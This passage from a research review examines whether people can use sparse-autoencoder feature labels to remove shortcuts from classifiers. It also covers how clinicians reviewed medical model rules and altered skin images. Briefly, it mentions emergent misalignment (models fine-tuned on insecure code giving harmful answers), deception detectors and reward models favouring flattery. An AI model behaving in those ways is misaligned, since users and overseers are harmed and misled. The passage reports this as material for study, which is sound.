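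This raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7% on Pythia and 86.7% on Gemma. SHIFT with retraining did better on both models, but by only about six points on Gemma. So for some tasks, someone who can list the core features may get most of the benefit without judging any candidates.

That won't always be possible. A radiologist may recognize pneumonia without being able to reduce it to 20 words, and the model's representation of a core word can encode the shortcut. If Pythia associates "nurse" with women, similarity to "nurse" will still partly indicate gender. This may be why the gender accuracy of Pythia's concept bottleneck stayed at 60.1%.

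### Features that people can read

The experiment makes a stronger case for showing reviewers SAE features. Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with ordinary neurons and gave up because almost none were interpretable. For example, one neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, capital letters, and numbers, and the researchers could not tell whether it had more to do with gender or profession.

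Using the answer key to choose neurons didn't solve the problem. Worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5% on Pythia, and on Gemma it fell to 5.6%, well below the original classifier's. The neurons that helped most with gender also helped with profession, so ablating them damaged both. Even a reviewer who knew exactly what such a neuron did would have to either leave the gender information in or remove some of the profession information with it.

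People outside the project also found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers recruited raters from an online community of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety and asked them to score how interpretable Pythia's features and neurons were, from 0 to 100.

| Average interpretability rating | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
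| The 30 with the largest effects on the biography classifier | 81.5 | 36.0 |

These ratings measure how clear a feature seems to the raters, not whether they understood it. The raters often described features by subject matter and overlooked grammar. They also never judged whether a feature mattered for telling professors from nurses, so their answers can't replace blinded verdicts.

The high rating for the most influential features suggests that this list was easy to read. A shortcut based on pronouns and first names produces features almost anyone can describe. The same reviewer might do much worse with a shortcut that depends on a biography's tone or the order in which it presents a career.

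### Removing a known signal without the usual data

In the introduction to an early version of their paper, Marks and colleagues claim that SHIFT works "even without knowing what those signals are in advance". They omit this phrase from the published introduction but still make the claim in a later section. An experiment cannot test this claim if its reviewers chose the signal.

Most methods for removing a shortcut from a model require labelled examples in which the shortcut and the right answer disagree, such as biographies of male nurses. Sometimes nobody can collect them, for instance when all the examples of one class come from one source and all the examples of the other class come from another. The paper's main argument is that SHIFT lets someone who knows or suspects what the shortcut is remove it without such examples.

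One of the method's authors has since said that they were not sure interpretability had helped to discover a spurious correlation in this experiment. They were more impressed that people could remove a known one without labelled data that isolated it. They attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated.

Suppose two classifiers, one using profession and the other gender, give the same answer on every available input. We cannot tell them apart by their answers, but we might by examining the features behind those answers.

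Critics have questioned whether SHIFT really manages without examples in which profession and gender point to different answers. The reviewers interpreted features using passages from a large general text collection, which presumably includes male nurses and female professors. Those passages have no profession labels, but they can show that a feature responds to "she" whatever the woman's job. The author replied that the training biographies alone would probably have been enough to interpret the features. The biographies could not strictly rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when the word refers to a nurse, but that would be a very odd feature for a model to learn. Such alternatives may be harder to dismiss with subtler shortcuts and larger models.

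Another doubt is whether the situation arises in practice. People willing to put a lot of effort into interpreting a model could often collect the missing examples instead. SHIFT is most useful when those examples can't be collected, which was not true of the biographies because the researchers already had a balanced set and withheld it from the method.

The author also expects SHIFT to fail on some of the problems that motivated it. For example, a classifier meant to identify true statements might instead learn to identify statements that intelligent people believe are true. Features for "true" and "believed by intelligent people" would respond to almost the same texts, so a reviewer who sees only those texts would struggle to tell them apart, just as someone who sees only the classifier's answers would struggle to tell what it had learned.

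Other cases should be easier. For example, a system meant to report whether a vault's contents are safe might instead report whether the security cameras make them look safe. Its answers would always depend on information about the cameras, and a reviewer might well notice features for cameras. So whether a person can recognize the shortcut depends partly on how different its features look from the ones the model should use.

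### Ten features for single words

In 2025, other researchers re-examined the Pythia experiment and argued that it was too simple to validate SHIFT. Of the 55 features that the original reviewers had marked for removal, 10 came from the embedding layer, where the model looks up each word or piece of a word separately, before combining it with its neighbours. A feature there can only respond to particular words, so reading one is much like reading an entry in a word list.

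They ablated those 10 features alone, then the other 45 alone. They also tried a method without SAEs, in which they deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the biased set.

| Pythia, balanced set | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 condemned features ablated | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding features ablated | 85.6% | 72.3% |
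| Only the other 45 ablated | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Removing only the 10 word-level features had nearly the same effect as removing all 55, and deleting gendered words worked as well as SHIFT with retraining. With another model, the researchers trained a classifier directly on the embeddings, before the model processed the words further. After they deleted the gendered words from the biased set, the classifier reached 92.7% on balanced biographies.

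At the layer used in the original experiment, SHIFT with retraining did better than deleting words, with an overall accuracy of 93.1% compared with 86.5%. Someone with only biased data might not know that layer 1 was the better choice. Still, a method as complex as SHIFT needs to beat simple alternatives by a clear margin, and it does not do so on this task.

The critics blame the dataset and say their results do not show that SHIFT is a bad method. The author quoted above accepts part of the criticism. The success of word deletion shows that the task is easier than expected, so the author is less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated shortcuts, but it doesn't change the argument about missing data.

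If most of the benefit came from features for words such as "she", as the critique suggests, the judgements that mattered most required almost no skill. The reviewer only had to know that being a woman doesn't make someone a nurse. The result would then be very little evidence of whether a radiologist can tell if a faint pattern in a lung image comes from disease or from the scanner.

Deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem. A reviewer who didn't know might learn it from SHIFT's list, where dozens of features concern women, but could probably learn it with much less effort from an ordinary list of the words that best separate the two classes. Comparing blinded reviewers who saw one list or the other would show whether the SAE features helped.

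The critics would like to see SHIFT improve detectors of deception, which a single word seldom reveals, or remove the features that lead reward models to favour flattery. They also recommend comparing it each time with simple methods such as word deletion. They note that follow-up studies had already shown promising results on more complex datasets, but still in rather artificial settings.

### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

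In one of these follow-ups, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues ablate selected directions in a language model's activations while fine-tuning it. The candidate directions are SAE features or principal components (the directions along which a set of activations varies most). Reviewers interpret the candidates and mark the ones that represent unwanted concepts.

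Let h be the model's activations at some layer, and let u₁, …, uₖ be perpendicular directions of length one that span everything the reviewers marked. During fine-tuning, the method replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − … − (h · uₖ)uₖ

This removes only the part of h that lies along the marked directions. SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the shortcut, whereas here the model has to learn the task without the marked concepts from the start.

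The researchers applied the method to three tasks. The most demanding involved *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablating the marked concepts reduced these answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the narrow task.

This is a more convincing test than the biographies because insecure code has no obvious set of words, such as pronouns, to delete. The reviewers had to connect directions inside the model with hostile behaviour that the training data never showed.

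This is still a test of removing a known problem. Other researchers had already described emergent misalignment, so anyone reading the candidates would have a good idea of what to look for. The reviewers also cannot block a concept that none of the directions captures, a limitation of any fixed list.

### Blinded readers and named shortcuts in 2026

No study from 2026 appears to have asked blinded people to mark SAE features as spurious. The closest is a validation exercise in *From Input to Output* (2026), which describes each feature by the inputs that activate it and by its effect on the model's output. Two annotators judged the descriptions of 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. They rated how well each description fitted and how plausible the combined interpretation was, each on a scale of one to five.

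Their plausibility ratings were within one point of each other for 92.5% of the features, with a rank correlation of 0.865. They agreed less often on how the descriptions were related, choosing the same one of three labels for 28 of the 40 features.

The annotators also largely agreed with the system. When a score of four or more counted as plausible, one annotator matched it on 38 of the 40 features and the other on 37. This is encouraging for the reading step, but such a small sample could miss weaknesses on unusual features. The annotators were blinded to scores, which is different from being blinded to a shortcut, and nobody asked them whether any feature was irrelevant to a task.

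*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a language model rather than experts to decide which internal directions to remove. The method breaks the last four layers of a CLIP model into 4,096 directions and describes each with up to five concepts. GPT-5-mini then rates, from one to five, how strongly the concepts relate to "background" or "location". The method treats any direction that scores three or more as spurious and removes it before the model is tested on Waterbirds.

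The instructions name the shortcut, so this judge has even less to recognize than the researchers who looked for gender in Pythia. It only matches each description to a category someone else chose, and it never assesses whether a direction helps tell waterbirds from landbirds.

The paper uses a language model on the grounds that inspecting all 4,096 descriptions by hand is intractable, which may be too pessimistic. The reviewer who examined 10,000 ImageNet components for Neuhaus and colleagues spent about 4.5 seconds on each. At that speed, one person could read all the descriptions in a little over five hours, without being told to look for backgrounds.

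## Whether a feature does what its label says

A reviewer who ablates a feature labeled "female-associated words" may damage a classifier, even if they are right that such words have nothing to do with being a nurse. The feature might also respond to midwifery terms, or miss half of the female-associated words in the biographies. A label summarizes a small sample of a feature's activity, and a reviewer working through a long list rarely sees much more than that sample.

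### Writing and scoring a label

Most labels start from the passages that activate a feature most strongly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave a language model up to 15 such passages and asked it for a short description, such as "math expressions". Some researchers add passages on which the feature is inactive, to show where the pattern stops. Others also look at outputs, by listing the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce or by amplifying the feature and reading what the model writes. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider labels based on observed behaviour superficial. They train a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone.

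To score a label, researchers give it to a second language model and test whether that model can predict the feature's activity in new text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes three ways to do this:

- In *detection*, the scoring model decides whether each passage activates the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, each passage has certain words marked, and the scoring model decides whether those are the words that activate the feature.
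- *Surprisal* scoring measures how much the label helps a language model predict the text of a passage. A good label helps more with passages that activate the feature than with others.

Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only in passages about rivers, but its label is just "the word 'bank'". The label would do well at fuzzing, where the scoring model only has to spot the right word, but worse at detection if the test included passages about money. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices about the scoring pipeline, so a 0.9 from one project may not mean the same as a 0.9 from another.

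The usual test is also poor at detecting labels that are too broad. Korznikov and colleagues tested each label on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not, and counted the correct predictions. A feature that responds only to kidney stones might be labeled "medicine". If one of the 50 random passages were about medicine, 99 of the 100 predictions would still be correct. But a reviewer who ablated this feature to remove medical vocabulary would remove only vocabulary about kidney stones.

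### Features that miss texts matching their label

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is never in doubt. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" identified such words fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but did not respond to the word "short". A second feature, which responded to "short" in its various spellings, was active instead.

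The cause is how SAEs learn. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about the word "short", each of length one and perpendicular to the other. The model represents "short" as s + w. An SAE could reconstruct this with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single feature that points along s + w, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but training penalizes total activation, so the SAE learns the single feature. The general "starts with S" feature must then be inactive on "short", or the SAE would count s twice. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. They reproduced it in a simulation by making one of four known features occur only together with another.

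They also checked that the model uses the absorbed information. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on whether the model gave S as the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and more often in SAEs with more features or fewer active at once. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature dominates.

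In the biographies, a feature for "midwife" might similarly combine nursing with gender. Ablating a general "female" feature would then leave part of the shortcut, while ablating "midwife" would remove something the classifier needs. SHIFT would list the "midwife" feature if it had a large effect, but the reviewer couldn't tell from the label that it also contained gender. This is speculation, since Chanin and colleagues studied only spelling. Absorption can't have left much usable gender information in the SHIFT experiment itself, because the retrained classifiers' answers matched gender only about 52% of the time.

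Absorption is one reason a feature may be inactive on texts that seem to fit it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens, whatever the cause. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write 10 similar ones. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it. The method uses no label, so a badly worded label cannot lower the score.

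In an SAE with about a million features, most of the 2,061 features analysed scored well. But of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to no more than half of the new passages, including 23 (2%) that responded to no more than a fifth. The correlation between label scores and sensitivity was only 0.24.

To check whether the new passages had failed because they were poor imitations, human annotators, including at least one of the researchers, compared passages with a feature's known examples without knowing where each had come from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of 24 passages that had activated it. So the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the quality of the passages.

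The 6% may be too low for SAE features in general. The researchers left out rare features and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79% of the features they sampled from SAEs of this size. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The narrower features in larger SAEs therefore tend to miss more of what their labels describe, and a reviewer who ablates one leaves the shortcut in place wherever that feature was inactive.

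Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, give a medical example from a search system that uses SAE features to match questions with passages. The question was which laboratory tests newborns on oral retinoids need, and how often. The best passage recommended testing blood fats and liver function every three months, but it didn't contain the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and the features labelled "laboratory" and "surveillance" were both inactive on it. The system ranked this passage 23rd and a passage about monitoring acne patients fourth.

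### Words that accompany a concept

Those two features seem to depend on particular words, although readers would take their labels more broadly. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same is true of features that supposedly represent reasoning.

They found such features in the usual way, by giving language models worked solutions and ordinary web text and taking the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two. The top examples of these features were one piece of step-by-step reasoning after another. But worked solutions also contain phrases such as "let us" and "wait" far more often than web text does.

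In the first test, the researchers inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. That range includes small effects, and the researchers counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. The effect was large for 23% to 66% of the features in the paper's 14 main comparisons.

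They then examined 248 features that had passed this test. The language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation of what each one responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that should activate the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine written in the style of a worked solution. The other was a paraphrase of real reasoning that should leave the feature inactive. The first kind counted if the feature reached half of its highest activity on real reasoning, and the second if it stayed below 5%. Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature.

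Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and a search that persistent might find them for almost any feature. The main experiments did not include features with uncontroversial meanings, so they don't show how often a sound feature would fail the same test. The study is good evidence that these features do not track reasoning reliably, but it doesn't measure how often they would mislead a reviewer on ordinary text.

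Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose a piece of reasoning activates one fixed direction for a recurring word at strength 1 and spreads the rest of its content over 100 other directions, typically at strength 0.1 each. In their simplified model, the penalty on activation reduces every strength by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the word's direction keeps 80% of its strength. Only about 5 of the other 100 directions remain active, and the sum of the squared strengths across those 100 falls to about 1% of its original value, so the SAE would keep the word but lose most of the reasoning.

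This misreading is especially harmful to anyone looking for shortcuts. Suppose a classifier marks exam answers and rewards phrases like "let us". If the feature for those phrases is labelled "step-by-step reasoning", the reviewer will judge it relevant and keep it. That judgement is correct for the label, but the shortcut stays in the model. If the label had been "phrases such as 'let us'", the same reviewer would probably have removed the feature.

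### Strongest examples and ordinary activity

A feature's strongest activations may also differ from the rest. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that top examples often looked clean and coherent, while the weaker activations, more than 98% of the total, were different and much noisier. Ablation sets all of the feature's activations to zero, including those the reviewer never saw.

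Each weak activation matters less than a strong one, but weak activations are much more common. SHIFT adds up a feature's effects over all the words in a biography, so a feature could make the list because of its frequent weak activations while its label describes its rare strong ones. Removing that feature could then destroy something useful.

The obvious remedy is to show weaker examples too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases its labels on up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the feature's activations. For images, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) sets up a comparison between top examples alone and top examples alongside reconstructions with the feature amplified or suppressed. However, its benchmark excludes features that respond more strongly to backgrounds, so it can't show whether such displays would help with a shortcut like the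 one in Waterbirds.

Some features make more sense as predictions about the next word. Parkhamchuk and Payne found one that predicts words about applications, though its automatic label described only the preceding text. A feature that predicts "her" might likewise respond mostly to prepositions. A reviewer who saw a label about prepositions would have no reason to suspect that the feature involves gender, and would leave it in place. Labels that also cover outputs, like those in *From Input to Output*, make this mistake less likely.

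### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether high scores show that an SAE has found the features a model uses. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features. All four types of SAE they tried reproduced about 71% of the variation in the more realistic version of these data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of which were among the most frequent. If real models behave similarly, an SAE might never give a rare shortcut its own feature, so the reviewer would never see it.

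Real language models have no list of true features to compare against, so the researchers built SAEs with parts that could not fully learn. In the most successful version, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to where it started. Its labels scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, this version scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

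Training could still turn the directions in this "close to random" version by up to 37 degrees and determine when each feature was active. Versions that restricted training further did worse. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When they instead fixed at random which inputs would activate each feature, only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7. Training clearly helps, even though the usual scores hardly distinguish a fully trained SAE from a restricted one.

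The comparison doesn't show that the labels are wrong. A score of 0.87 means that the label usually predicts when the feature is active, however the feature arose. But the score can't establish that the feature corresponds to a single concept in the model. A direction with an accurate label might overlap with several such concepts, and ablating it would then remove a little of each. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs.

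### How well people read features

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the first 50 labels from one SAE for Gemma-2-2B and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Delphi, a widely used labelling program, had produced the labels.

| Reason for failure | Labels, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described inputs when the feature was about outputs | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

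With so few labels, the true rate for this SAE could plausibly be from 26% to 52%, and other layers or models may differ. The three unclear labels were technically correct, which leaves 16 that could mislead a careful reader. Parkhamchuk and Payne also cite Tian and colleagues as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but only 6% of those with high-scoring labels responded to half or fewer of the new passages.

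They then asked experts in interpreting language models to label 27 features. The experts could test their own prompts and amplify the features. Delphi and a language-model agent with similar tools labelled the same features. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the labels.

| Average score on 27 features | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
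| Embedding similarity | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The scores in the first two rows measure how well Haiku could apply a label, so the experts' low scores may not mean that they read the features badly. The experts had aimed for completeness, including edge cases and effects on the output. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

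Embedding similarity compares the meaning of the label with that of each passage, without asking a model to apply the label as a rule. The experts did almost as well as the automatic methods on this measure, so the low scores are poor evidence that experts misread features. The low scores do show that a more complete label can be harder for a model to use. People might also find such labels harder to use, but the post did not test this.

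In two other experiments, people used labels that a model had written. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each saw labels for 50 features and, for each label, chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated the feature. With the best labelling method, they chose correctly 43.67 times out of 50 on average (87%), where guessing would give 25. The test is demanding because a label that is too broad fits both texts.

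Bouchacourt and Brison recruited five medical experts, who read 30 labels from the medical search system, each with one passage. The experts rated from 1 to 4 how likely each passage was to activate the feature. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of the 30 passages. For the other three, the experts expected the feature to be inactive, but it was active.

This is the most direct evidence that domain experts can use feature labels, but it is limited. The researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of 3,072. Labels for a broader selection did much worse in the automatic test, where a model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.44 with the features' actual activity on similar medical texts and 0.23 to 0.33 on other collections. The experts' averaged ratings reached 0.81, but on an easier selection. Averaging five experts' ratings also hides how often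 a single expert would be wrong, and with only 30 features, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. The experts didn't judge whether any feature was relevant to a task.

### Near misses and trial ablations

A reviewer can test a label before acting on it with two kinds of text. The first fits the label but avoids the usual words, such as a passage about liver tests for a feature labelled "laboratory". If the feature stays inactive on such text, ablating it will leave part of the concept in the model. The second contains the usual words without the concept, such as the complaint about the coffee machine. If the feature activates on it, the label probably overstates what the feature detects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* automates part of this search by testing labels on passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar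 direction is active.

These tests are practical for a short list. The falsification procedure of Ma and colleagues took about two hours for up to 20 features on one graphics processor. At the rate for 20 features, roughly six minutes each, SHIFT's 67 features for Pythia would take about seven hours. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which also looks for counterexamples, cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so the same list would cost $26 to $114.

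Near misses show when a feature is active, while temporarily ablating the feature shows how it affects the classifier's answers. If ablating "female-associated words" changes the answers on biographies that contain no such words, the label has missed something, and reading those biographies may reveal what. To check whether other features contain part of the shortcut, the reviewer can keep the feature ablated, replace "she" with "he" in a few biographies, and see whether the answers still change. Pronouns are easy to replace, but few people could edit an X-ray so that it seemed to come from a different scanner.

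A trial ablation that changes nothing can be falsely reassuring. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption in Gemma-2-2B after layer 17, because by then the model had copied the first letter from the word to the position where it produces its answer. Ablating a feature at the original word then had little effect, even though the model still represented the letter.

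## Physicians reviewing rules, altered images and heatmaps

A rule such as "asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia" needs no label, so a reviewer can immediately judge whether it makes sense. Medical models have produced many candidates that are nearly as easy to read, and the people who review them have years of medical training.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The model adds up a separate contribution from each feature and some pairs of features, and a person can inspect each contribution as a graph. One graph showed that a history of asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk.

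Physicians could explain why. Hospitals considered asthmatic patients with pneumonia to be at high risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The correlation was real, but sending asthmatics home because of a model that relied on it would have denied them the care that lowered their death rate.

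Physicians recognized this shortcut from their knowledge of how hospitals work, since asthma itself does not protect the lungs. A hospital could still reasonably keep the rule if it only wanted to forecast deaths under its existing practices.

The case is a famous success, but it is weak evidence of how often physicians succeed. The 2015 model made the asthma rule visible, but the researchers already knew about that fault from an earlier project on the same problem. We also can't estimate from a single rule how often physicians miss faults or raise false alarms.

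### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) showed clinicians a whole list of rules for predicting deaths in hospital. They derived the rules from the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, using 17 variables, including age, heart rate and blood tests. Their algorithm built many small decision trees and turned each path through a tree into a rule, such as "over 75, with low blood pressure and a low coma score". A regression then kept the 126 most useful rules.

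Fifteen hospital and intensive-care clinicians in San Francisco reviewed the rules. For each rule, they saw the typical values and ranges for the patients it covered, next to those for all patients. They rated the covered patients' risk of death on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". All 15 rated every rule, taking 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule.

The researchers ranked the 126 groups by the clinicians' average rating and again by actual mortality, and measured disagreement as

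ΔRank = rank by actual mortality − rank by clinicians' rating

A group ranked 30th by mortality and 79th by the clinicians' ratings would score −49, the most extreme overestimate in the study.

The clinicians did not see the actual mortality, so they could not invent reasons for it and accept a faulty rule. They predicted the outcome for groups the algorithm had chosen, so the method combines recognizing with anticipating.

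Overall, the groups that clinicians considered riskier had higher mortality. Gennatas and colleagues then examined the 12 rules with the largest disagreements, six in each direction.

| Clinicians' error relative to the data | Rules | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimated the risk of low coma scores with a slower heart rate | 3 | None |
| Overestimated the risk of old age | 2 | Clinicians misjudged the risk |
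| Overestimated the risk of a very low coma score | 1 | Miscoded variable |
| Underestimated the risk of high urea or bilirubin in the blood | 4 | Clinicians misjudged the risk |
| Underestimated the risk of a high oxygen ratio | 2 | Hidden confounder |

The miscoded variable was the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. Staff could not assess patients with a breathing tube, so the database gave them the lowest possible score. A very low score therefore often meant only that the patient had a tube, but the clinicians took it to mean a deep coma and expected more deaths. Mortality was 19% among the 6,493 patients with a tube and 28% among the 1,236 patients without one who scored below 8.

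The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe, and a high value is normally a good sign. But 54% of patients had no recorded value and were given the average, 332.6, which is just below the two rules' cutoffs of about 337 and 342. So the patients above the cutoffs were ones with real measurements, about 60% of whom had breathing tubes. Above the lower cutoff, mortality was 13% for patients with a tube and 4.6% for those without. The clinicians were right about the physiology, but the model was using the ratio to detect the tube.

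Physicians would probably have missed this shortcut if they had been asked only whether the oxygen ratio is relevant to survival, because any physician would say yes. The ratio was the most important variable both for a model predicting deaths and for one predicting the clinicians' ratings. The fault appeared only because the researchers asked about the direction and size of the effect in a specific group of patients.

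The clinicians' ratings showed which rules to investigate, but the researchers identified the breathing tube. They confirmed the miscoding with the team that maintained the database, and used a later release to work out who had been intubated. Two other researchers, one of them Caruana, pointed out the problem with the missing oxygen values.

Disagreement wasn't a reliable sign of a shortcut either. The paper traces only three of the 12 flagged rules to faulty data and attributes the disagreement on six to clinician error. The three unexplained rules also involve low coma scores, so the miscoding may have affected them too, but even then half of the flagged rules would be false alarms.

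Some of the clinicians' apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. The paper concludes that they overestimated the danger of being over 80 when a patient's other measurements are good. But if doctors admit only the fitter patients of that age to intensive care, the data would understate the danger, much as they did for asthma. This is speculation, but it shows why mortality figures are an imperfect standard for judging the clinicians' answers.

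### Removing the rules that clinicians doubted

The researchers next removed rules in order of disagreement and retrained the model on the rest. They tested it on two later datasets. One contained the same patients after the database team had recoded many variables, and the other contained new patients from 2008 to 2012.

Removing the most disputed rules improved performance on both sets. A model using only rules with low disagreement was significantly better than one using all 126 (p = 0.001), although the paper plots the scores and does not list them. The smaller set of rules also reached its best performance with about 400 patients, compared with about 800 for the full set. Performance fell again when only the 53 least disputed rules remained, probably because the model had become too simple.

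Removing rules made the model perform worse on held-out patients from the original data, which is expected if some of those rules were shortcuts. A developer who looked only at performance on these patients would have concluded that the clinicians' advice was harmful.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' knowledge. The main text does not report a test of removing the same number of rules at random, which would show whether a shorter list alone could explain the improvement. The filter also removed rules about urea and bilirubin that the researchers considered sound. The benefit of removing shortcuts must have outweighed that loss on these data, but it might not on other data.

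A gentler version of the method keeps all the rules and penalizes the disputed ones. In its simplest form, the penalty on rule k is proportional to

|ΔRankₖ| / Sₖ

where Sₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings for that rule. Suppose two rules both have a ΔRank of 40. If the ratings for one have a standard deviation of 0.5 and those for the other have a standard deviation of 1, the rule on which the clinicians agree gets twice the penalty. The version that the researchers tested adds a large constant to the denominator, so that agreement among clinicians can change the penalty by at most 20%. It gave similar results to removing rules outright.

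Someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize disagreement. Gennatas and colleagues warn that, given enough data, tuning the penalty on patients from the same source as the training data would set it to zero, because the shortcuts still work there. They recommend tuning it on data from another institution. A hospital with such data could also test each rule directly, so the clinicians' ratings are most useful when outside data are scarce or when nobody knows why a rule has failed.

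### Two dermatologists and 960 pairs of images

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. Images don't come with rules for a physician to review, so the researchers generated pairs of altered photographs and asked dermatologists to describe how the photographs in each pair differed.

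For each classifier, the researchers trained a network to redraw photographs so that the classifier would give a chosen answer. Training rewarded the network for producing realistic images, achieving that answer, and making changes it could undo. The network then made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph. If the malignant version had a darker mole and a pinker background, both changes had presumably helped change the classifier's answer.

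That inference fails if the network also changes things that don't affect the classifier's output. The researchers showed that an earlier version of the technique had this weakness. They added a red dot to every melanoma photograph used to train the redrawing network, but the classifier was never trained on images with the dot. The earlier version still altered the dot, which could have led a reviewer to believe that the classifier relied on it. The revised version did not alter the dot.

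The reviewers were two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, who also co-wrote the study. They examined pairs made from 192 photographs, 100 taken through a skin microscope and 92 with ordinary cameras. With five classifiers, each dermatologist had 960 pairs to examine. They took about half an hour for every 20 pairs, so all 960 would have taken each of them roughly 24 hours. The researchers excluded 4% of the images because one of the dermatologists could not assess them.

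The dermatologists worked independently and did not know which image in each pair was meant to look malignant. The researchers also shuffled together the pairs from different classifiers. For the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists described every difference in their own words. The researchers then grouped these descriptions into a list of attributes for the remaining pairs, but still allowed free text. Nobody had planted a shortcut in the classifiers, so there was no hidden answer for the dermatologists to know.

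| Attribute | Typical effect on the classifiers | Medical assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, with one exception | Relevant |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant | Relevant |
| Irregular network of pigment | More malignant for three classifiers | Relevant |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varied between classifiers | Debatable |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Often more benign, but more malignant in some ordinary photographs | Debatable |
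| Reddened skin | Varied between classifiers and types of photograph | Debatable |
| Pink tint or different lighting | Varied between classifiers | Almost certainly undesirable |

Darker lesions were the most common difference for every classifier. In the table, only ModelDerm, an academic classifier, treated darker lesions in microscope images as more benign, and it had never been trained on such images. Lesion darkness is a relevant feature, but ModelDerm used it in the wrong direction, so a reviewer who only had to mark features as relevant or spurious would have missed the error.

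The researchers tested the pink tint directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 images in the microscope collection and recording how the classifiers' answers changed. Making the images pinker shifted the answers of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards benign and those of Scanoma, one of the smartphone apps, towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. This is strong evidence that the dermatologists had interpreted the tint correctly. The researchers could not test most of the other attributes this way, because attributes such as an irregular pigment network are too hard to add or remove on their own.

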